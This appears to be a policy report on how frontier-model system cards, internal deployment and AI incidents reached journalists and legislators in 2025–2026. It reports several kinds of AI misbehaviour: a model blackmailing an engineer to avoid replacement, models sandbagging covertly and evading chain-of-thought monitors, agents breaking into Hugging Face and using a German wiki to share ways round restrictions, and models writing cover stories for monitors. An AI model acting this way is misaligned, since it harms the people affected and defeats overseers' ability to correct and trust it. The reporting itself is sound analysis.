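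The letter came 157 days after the release and 135 days after the card. It concerned Google's failure to publish rather than any finding about the model. PauseAI's members had brought the matter to parliamentarians by emailing their MPs and asking them to sign. The episode is good evidence that legislators can react to a missing card, but it doesn't show that any of them read the card once it was published.

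### Use inside the company before a card exists

Even when a developer publishes a system card on release day, the public usually has no card during internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company, because developers write cards for releases. During this period, staff may have the model write code, run experiments or generate data for training other models. If the model behaves badly, it can damage the company's own systems or reach outside them. Someone may also steal it.

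Anthropic gave an unusually clear account of this period for Mythos Preview. Early in training, staff saw signs that the model would be very capable. They were worried enough that, for the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to get some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. After the review, Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026. It published the card 42 days later, disclosing problematic actions by early internal versions and problems that it had found in its own safety processes after using the model.

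Not all 42 days should count as lost warning time. Anthropic doesn't say when it discovered the extent of the model's cyber skills, and the early signs it describes concerned general ability. The model was also still changing. Most of the card's results come from the final version, and a card written in February would have described an earlier one. Still, a developer can issue a short notice before it has a full set of results.

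OpenAI did so with Astra, publishing its "cannot rule out" post on 7 August 2026, the day after staff reached that conclusion and 27 days before the card. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release. At least some decision makers therefore knew about the delay almost four weeks before they could have read the card.

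The August announcement is easy to confuse with an earlier pause, which Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. OpenAI had stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, though the incident had shown how urgent they were. Neither pause stopped all work on Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It had held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August, six days before the system card came out.

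According to the Astra card, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all of the model's tool use, with alerts to staff who could stop the work. The model also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. The card's section on internal deployment gives no dates for these steps, so the 28 days in the table are a minimum.

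To estimate how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI also had it continue 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged task, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. The rate was very low, about six in 10,000, but a company that runs agents on a large scale could still see many such cases.

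### Models that may never get a card

If a developer never releases a model, it may never write a card for it. Fortune (2026) reported that a model OpenAI had neither released nor named played a key role in the Hugging Face incident, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened. The unreleased model had no public card, and a decision maker who followed only system cards would have had no warning of the security breach.

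In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a less dramatic case. It was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, work by AI agents and data generation, and had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the model as apparently more powerful than the Mythos models. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though it was smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company told Axios it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. It was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

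When a model has no system card, the Risk Report partly fills the gap, since it covers models in internal use. But the reports come months apart, so staff could be using a model for some time before the public reads about it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. According to the report, the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

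Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

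Mills' sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how many employees share their view or which tests they had in mind. Neither company's reply, as she reports it, denies the central claim. The Astra card also supports part of the account. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their own written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with more control over its written reasoning could more easily mislead those who monitor it. OpenAI wrote that it would not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are well aligned. If OpenAI reached that limit with a model it kept internal, no release would prompt it to publish a card with the result.

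### What a card can still change on release day

A card published on release day comes too late to influence the decision to release, but some readers can still use it. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI switched Astra off by default for business customers, so an administrator could read the card before turning the model on. In the card's simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra more often than its predecessor for searching for credentials. A cautious administrator might therefore keep it away from systems where passwords are easy to find.

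Individual subscribers had less time. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying users "over the coming days". Notebookcheck reported that the rollout reached the Plus plan a day later, though only in the Work and Codex tools.

Operators of critical systems can start patching on release day, but attackers can start trying to get round the model's safeguards the same day. The more useful warnings about Astra came earlier, in two posts. The first, on 7 August, gave operators 27 days' notice of a possible danger, but contained no test scores or examples of what the model had attacked. The second, on 1 September, described specific attacks two days before the first customers got the model. Astra had built an attack that took over a hardened browser when it opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.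 It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI was also directly contacting the maintainers of software in which Astra had found two zero-days during one test, so they did not have to rely on the system card for the warning.

Legislators and regulators can do little about a model that is already on sale, but they can use its card to prepare for the next one, for example by asking the developer which models it is now running internally. The next model may already be in training by the time the card appears. OpenAI, for example, had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra before it published the card.

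If developers published system cards earlier, the evidence in them would be less complete. Even on 3 September, the evidence on Astra was unfinished. AISI had found that Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects in simulated hacking exercises. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and AISI was still running experiments to learn whether this affected its behaviour. Developers could therefore publish a short notice as soon as they find a serious capability and a full card later, roughly as OpenAI did with Astra.

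## What journalists take from system cards

Few ministers or water company managers are likely to open a system card on the day it comes out. If they hear of a finding that week, it will probably be through the news. Journalists often have only hours to pick a headline from a document that can run to hundreds of pages, and their choice affects which findings officials ever learn about.

### From the card to the news story

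A developer can brief reporters before they have had time to read the card. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. "I think it might be about this model," he replied, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quoted his line in the first half of its headline and gave the model's Critical cyber rating in the second.

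OpenAI had also told reporters what to look for in its two posts before the release. In the second, it promised that the system card would give more detail on its safety tests.

Some specialists do read the whole document. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison posted notes on the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 25 May 2025, three days after Anthropic published it. He noted that it was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for the previous Claude model. Celia Ford examined Astra for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, which included her findings in its weekly edition the next day.

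General outlets reach many more people, and Astra's cyber rating appeared in outlets in Japan and the United States within a week. ITmedia NEWS, a Japanese technology site, published a story at 8.19 a.m. Tokyo time on 4 September, when it was still release day in California. Its headline, in translation, said that OpenAI had opened Astra to some organisations and that its cyber ability was the first to reach "Critical". WBAP, a Texas talk radio station, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) on its website on 8 September. Two days later, Campus Technology, a magazine for university technology staff, published *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

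### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons. The system card also described a staged test in which the model blackmailed an engineer.

In the test, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to Anthropic, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and having the same values as Opus 4. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different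 values.

Anthropic disclosed in the card that it had designed the scenario to leave the model two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. The 84% figure measures how often the model chose blackmail when it had almost no other options, so it provides little evidence of how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

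TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Anyone who read only these headlines would think the model did this whenever someone tried to switch it off. Further down in their articles, TechCrunch explained that Anthropic had set up the scenario to make blackmail a last resort, and the BBC quoted the phrase "rare and difficult to elicit".

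Journalists also covered the safeguards, though they got less attention. Time magazine ran an exclusive on them, including an interview in which Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, discussed the danger that the model could help someone make a pathogen. Axios used the headline "Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail", but it also reported that Anthropic had placed the model on the third of its four safety levels, largely because of the weapons risk.

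Willison's post shows that someone can read the whole card and still give an unbalanced account. He quoted the blackmail passage at length and called the model's efforts to preserve itself "proper science fiction". On biology, he quoted only one sentence, in which Anthropic reported better knowledge in some areas but "mixed performance" on dangerous knowledge about weapons. He did not mention the new safeguards. Part of the reason may be that a blackmailing assistant is easier to describe than "mixed performance".

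The coverage also made Opus 4 look more unusual than it was. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, as often as Opus 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. A company that tests for such behaviour and publishes the results can expect worse headlines than one that doesn't test for it.

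### What OpenAI reported about monitoring Astra

Besides the cyber rating, OpenAI warned in the Astra card that the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, had become harder to monitor. OpenAI uses another model, the monitor, to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model's monitorability is how well such checks work. To measure it, OpenAI has a model do something a grader can verify, such as cheating on a coding task, and counts how often the monitor detects it. Some monitors are given only the reasoning, some only the actions, and some both.

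Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several of these tests. In one, OpenAI told both models to deliberately fail some questions on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. Both models' accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. That weakens other parts of a system card too, because developers use low scores as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

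Other results were more reassuring. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected every successful attack. OpenAI also asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while it worked on code. Astra solved some of them, but the monitor always detected the hidden work.

AISI found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. Without writing down its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes (its "time horizon"), compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI cautioned that the mathematics result might be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

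OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. This caveat is important but covers only part of the evidence. In tests where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, its reasoning still gave the monitor less information than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter. In the decoy test, OpenAI told Astra to attack but did not tell it to hide anything. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning still made it write less, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning then missed some of the attacks.

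### How outlets reported Astra

Most headlines were about the cybersecurity finding. InfoQ, a site for software developers, published *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The consumer technology site TechRadar ran the headline *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity, releases it anyway* (Fadilpašić, 2026), followed by a supposed reason. Android Central led with "hacking risks in check". The business technology site eWeek gave more weight to monitoring in *GPT-6 Astra: Why OpenAI's New Model Is So Controversial*.

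| Outlet | Emphasis of the headline | Where the monitoring finding appeared |
|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | "AGI era" and Critical rating | Subheading |
| InfoQ | Critical rating | Summary, as a "substantial decline" |
| Campus Technology | Critical rating | Article, with OpenAI's caveat about adversarial tests |
| ITmedia NEWS | Critical rating | Not in headline or summary |
| WBAP | "Critical" warning | Not in headline or summary |
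| TechRadar (Fadilpašić) | Hacking ability and the decision to release | Not in headline or summary |
| Android Central | Hacking risks under control | Article, as "one big weakness" |
| eWeek | Controversy | Article, as the "central tension" |

Seven of these eight headlines mention hacking or the cyber rating, and none mentions monitoring. A TechRadar opinion piece came closer to mentioning it. *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* goes on to describe a model "we may never fully understand". Ford's headline for Transformer was "GPT-6 Astra might be too powerful to understand or control". These are only a few of the outlets that covered the launch, so the proportions may not hold across the press.

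The reports of the cyber rating were mostly accurate, but they were less reliable on details and causes. TechSpot reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had warned in the card that this score might be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time on OpenAI's own version of the test, which used flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The two tests were scored somewhat differently, but a security officer would still draw a different conclusion from the lower score.

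The word "Critical" also didn't convey the disagreement in the evidence. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into a hardened browser, but Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Irregular did find that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol.

Headlines erred in both directions. Android Central's "in check" was too reassuring, since OpenAI thought it likely that some prompts could get around the safeguards of any such model. TechRadar's headline erred the other way by saying that OpenAI had released Astra "because it took 'years of research and big bets'". OpenAI's stated reason in the card was its leaders' judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. Readers may doubt that judgement, but they should at least know that OpenAI gave it as the reason.

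Monitoring was harder to report. The news site Forkast wrote that the controllability of Astra's chain of thought "has improved", from 16.1% to 60.9%. The figures are right, but the change is for the worse, because the model has gained control over its reasoning. The mistake is understandable, since most people would take "controllable" to mean that humans are in control. OpenAI explained this in the card, but only in the section on monitoring.

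In a story about another matter, Reuters wrote without qualification that Astra "could evade human monitoring". Campus Technology kept the caveat about adversarial tests and added that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. Its account was therefore closer to OpenAI's summary, but that summary plays down the weaker results from ordinary tests. It would have been accurate to write that Astra can often hide its intentions, especially when told to, from monitors that read only its reasoning, but much less often from monitors that also see its actions.

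### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI released Astra, journalists already had a real case of agents getting out of control, the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI later published a technical report on the break-in. TechSpot reported that researchers from the outside groups METR and Redwood Research examined roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

In the Astra card, OpenAI repeatedly mentions the incident at Hugging Face. It cites the incident as the reason for stricter controls on training and testing, and as the inspiration for new tests. It also admits that earlier models' misbehaviour was "meaningfully more severe" during the incident than in ordinary coding work. It refers readers to the technical report for an account of what happened. Someone who read only the card would learn that the incident was serious, but not how long it went on or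 how OpenAI found out.

OpenAI used one of the new tests to argue that Astra was safer. In the test, models attempted very hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking a decoy placed outside the permitted target. At the highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. TechSpot called this OpenAI's biggest piece of safety evidence and gave Sol's figure as 48%, perhaps from another OpenAI document. OpenAI was more cautious in the card, noting that the test covered only two planted services.

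### The German website

On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI published the Astra card, Reuters revealed another incident. The Canadian news channel CP24 ran the story under the headline *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions.

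Two researchers brought this to light, rather than a system card or a company announcement. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and shared their report exclusively with Reuters. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs pointed to cloud services that OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

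Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said some investigators wanted to look more widely at such activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

OpenAI called the claims about its legal team false. A spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. The spokesperson also said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in that incident report. OpenAI had disclosed relevant incidents, according to the spokesperson. Bonifacic (2026) reported later that day in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* that OpenAI was investigating.

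The main part of the Astra card does not mention the German website. It does discuss Hugging Face, which also involved other models, and this weakens any argument that a card for Astra need not cover what earlier models did in May, before Astra's release. The card also has a section on agents that communicate without permission, including a test in which they find a simulated message board. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its improper instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. OpenAI traced this work to Hugging Face, where agents had also set up a message board, so whoever wrote the section may not have known about DseWiki. Readers would still have learned more if OpenAI had added that something similar had happened on a public website.

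If Reuters' sources are right, some officials knew about the website when OpenAI published the card. OpenAI amended the card only after the story was public, and the website is not in its list of changes. A system card describes tests of one model, and a decision maker reading it cannot tell which real incidents the developer has left out.

Other outlets picked up the story within hours and introduced errors. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters report under the headline *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, wrongly crediting OpenAI with the disclosure. The summary of *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026), in The Next Web, described the activity as undetected until late August, although Reuters reported that the site's moderator had begun deleting pages in June. Transformer's weekly edition described the agents as "hacking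 into" the site, but the wiki accepted community edits, so they may not have needed to break in. Four days later, the headline of Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) added that the episode "stayed secret for weeks", which was closer to what Reuters had found.

### Whether vivid behaviour crowds out measured capability

A common complaint is that journalists cover strange or frightening behaviour while test results on dangerous capabilities go unread. Studies of AI coverage give some background. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the people and organisations cited came from industry. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho,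 2019) studied five major newspapers from 2009 to 2018. The newspapers discussed benefits more often than risks, but were more specific about risks.

Both studies predate the modern system card, and neither compares staged misbehaviour with measured capability. But the British result suggests why a card's findings tend to appear as product news. A reporter covering a launch has to fit the price, the speed and the danger into one article.

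*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, while others dealt with its present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but, at least in the short term, no less concerned about present harms. Editors have only one top headline, however, so stories about catastrophe could still displace stories about present harms in news coverage.

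With Opus 4, blackmail took some headlines that could have gone to the biological safeguards. With Astra, by contrast, the measured capability made the headlines, and the finding about the model's behaviour under monitoring appeared in subheadings and summaries. An editor can put "blackmail" or "Critical" in a headline without explaining it, but can hardly do the same with "AI Safety Level 3" or "chain-of-thought monitorability". Developers could therefore make serious findings easier to report by giving each one a plain name and a one-sentence explanation.

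Vivid stories can also get dull findings reported. Readers of the Reuters story about rogue agents on a German website also learned, if imprecisely, that OpenAI's new model was harder to monitor. TechSpot put the monitoring finding and the Hugging Face attack in the same subheading. Once agents had gone unnoticed for a week, reporters had an obvious reason to explain why monitoring matters.

Such stories can reach politicians too. Irwin (2026) recounted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that a viral post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the Hugging Face agents as "secret AI civilizations". Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the incident for METR, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The posts caught the attention of Senator Bernie Sanders, who called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development. But the same language made it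 easier for sceptics to dismiss the affair, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it "another Covid hoax".

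## What reached legislators, and what they did with it

In 2025, experts advising the governor of California quoted an OpenAI system card on biological weapons, and the state later passed a law to carry out their recommendations. In 2026, members of Congress had more evidence, including a real break-in by AI agents and a private demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos. But when the Senate left Washington at the start of October, Congress had passed none of its main bills on the safety of advanced AI.

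### The biology findings of 2025

The developers of three products warned in 2025 that AI might help novices make biological weapons. The first warning came in February, with OpenAI's deep research tool. OpenAI rated the tool "medium" for chemical and biological risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Its system card also contained the "on the cusp" warning about novices.

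The test results behind this forecast were mixed. Every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, and deep research without its extra safety training reached 62%. The released version scored at most 28% on 108 questions about how to fix serious errors in common laboratory procedures, while the median score for 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%. The virology questions were multiple choice, but the laboratory questions required written answers, which made them harder and more realistic. An official who saw only one of these results would think AI was either ahead of the experts or well behind them, depending on the test.

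Another test assessed the danger more directly, with questions on five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to its release. OpenAI designed it with Gryphon Scientific, a company that had worked with dangerous pathogens for national security purposes. A version of deep research without the extra safety training or web access scored above 20% at every stage. The released version reliably refused to answer.

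Anthropic followed in May with Claude Opus 4, whose results on dangerous biological knowledge were mixed. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and open a user's files. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

| Date | Product | What the developer concluded | What it did |
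|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | Its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices | Rated the tool medium and invested more in safeguards |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out that the model would help novices | Applied stronger safeguards than for any earlier model |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | It lacked definitive evidence that the model would help novices | Treated the model as High, as a precaution |

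No developer in these cases concluded that its model had definitely crossed the line. It was still sensible to add safeguards, since waiting for proof could have been dangerous. But the uncertainty weakened the case for a new law, because an opponent could truthfully reply that the companies had not shown that their models gave novices this help.

### The citation in California

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked a working group of experts to propose a policy. The group released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June.

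In the final version of its report, the group argued that the evidence of weapons risks had grown since March. The *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says the group quoted OpenAI's April system card for o3 and o4-mini, which repeated the "on the cusp" warning from the deep research card. The report therefore used a capability finding directly, 112 days after OpenAI first published it. Anka Reuel and Alexander Wan, who have both led studies of how developers report their tests, helped write the report, so the finding reached the governor through people who study such documents.

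The warning became less precise on its way to the public. OpenAI had written that its models might soon "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Time magazine's story about the California report, which a reader posted on the technology site Slashdot as *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, described AI as "on the cusp of letting novices create biological threats". Without the words "meaningfully help" and "known", a reader might think AI was the only thing a novice still needed. OpenAI had also stressed the physical security of dangerous materials, which a novice would have to get past no matter how good the AI's advice was.

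The warning was also becoming outdated. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 almost four weeks before the California report came out, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability 30 days after the report.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the new bill sought to implement the report's recommendations and was much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed. The state senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, and Newsom signed it in September, about seven months after the deep research card.

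California might well have passed the law without the card. Newsom had convened the working group after vetoing a bill about catastrophic harm, so the debate began before OpenAI gave its warning. OpenAI, a leading developer, added an admission that the danger was close, which the state could not easily dismiss as speculation by critics.

The cards are harder to connect to federal policy in 2025. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, six days after the ChatGPT agent card, and called for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. That card came too late to have shaped a plan that officials had spent months preparing. They may have known about the earlier cards, but biosecurity experts had recommended such screening for years.

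In February 2025, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican in the House, introduced a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist groups were using generative AI. The deep research card came out the same month, so it is unlikely to have prompted the bill. The House passed the bill in November, but the Senate had still not voted on it by March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

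### What members of Congress cited in 2026

On 4 August 2026, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to six senior officials about the Trump administration's handling of new AI models. Warner's office published the letter under the title *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators did not cite a system card. Their main example of the danger was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

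The senators were at least as concerned about the government's conduct. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days after the order. The senators feared that such unpredictable decisions would drive customers to Chinese models.

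The senators asked nine sets of questions and requested answers within 30 days. One set was about how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. System cards contain evidence on that point, but the senators did not ask whether officials used the cards.

The table compares this letter with other cases in which legislators or their advisers raised concerns.

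| Who raised the concern | What they relied on | Capability finding from a card? |
|---|---|---|
| California working group, June 2025 | OpenAI's biology warning | Yes, quoted directly |
| UK parliamentarians, August 2025 | Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, the complaint was about publication |
| House Homeland Security chair, June 2026 | A demonstration of Mythos | No |
| Five US senators, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and the Commerce order | No |
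| Senator Bernie Sanders, around September 2026 | Posts about the Hugging Face attack | No |

These are prominent cases, and a full survey of what legislators said might find other citations. Politicians probably prefer to cite an incident over a test result because an incident is easier to explain. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim and a date, and nobody had to explain a benchmark. But an incident gives no warning, because the harm has already happened. A test can reveal a capability before anyone misuses it, but legislators can act on the result only if someone brings it to their attention.

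### The demonstration to Andrew Garbarino

Almost 12 weeks after the Mythos Preview card was published, reports appeared of a closed-door demonstration of the model to Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (The News International, 2026) repeated what he had told Punchbowl News, which covers Congress. He said that Mythos, on Anthropic's instructions, had discovered a weakness in a banking system and used it to take money out of accounts, and that the model had then found and repaired the same weakness.

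"They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino said. He could explain in plain words that the model could break into a bank and could also help defend one, and everyone understands losing money from an account. Anthropic's card contained far more evidence, but a legislator would have had to work out what a score of 0.83 for reproducing software flaws meant for a bank.

A demonstration gives a less complete picture than the card, however, because the developer chooses the task and one success doesn't show how often the model fails or how well defended the target was. Anthropic also reported failures in the card, such as the one against simulated industrial equipment. A legislator who saw only the bank exercise might have overestimated the model, although Garbarino did see that it could also help defenders.

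He was less sure what to do, saying, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is." He praised Trump's executive order on AI-driven cyber threats and backed a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), their 269-page draft would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to regulators. Companies that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million a day.

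The demonstration clearly made Garbarino take the danger seriously, but it may not have changed what he did. As a Republican chair, he might have praised a Republican president's order anyway, and backing a draft bill is a small step. He also said that "95% of my colleagues" did not understand what was happening in AI. The figure was a guess, but he was well placed to make it. Private demonstrations may convince the few legislators who attend, but most members of Congress have to learn about the danger some other way.

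### Congress in September 2026

When OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, the Senate was in recess until the 14th. House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so members could campaign for the midterms. Irwin reported that Sanders, Trahan and Representative Greg Casar had each called for hearings on the Hugging Face attack, and that 20 representatives had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings. One congressional staffer said the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void".

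Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote in a Fortune commentary that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive had then called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive had agreed (*The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, 2026). Carson urged Congress to require incident reports and guarantee access for independent auditors. Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the next recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

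Johnson replied on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence".

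Members had plenty of proposals to choose from.

| Proposal | Main idea | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Published safety frameworks and audits; no state laws on AI development for three years | Lacked enough support |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Energy Department tests of advanced models, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressed leaders for a vote |
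| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A "kill switch" in powerful models; new federal power to order shutdowns | Lieu sought support |
| John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, with Ted Cruz | Innovation and accountability; details unpublished | Talks stalled |
| John Kennedy | An AI "emergency button" | Blocked in the Senate |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Newly announced |

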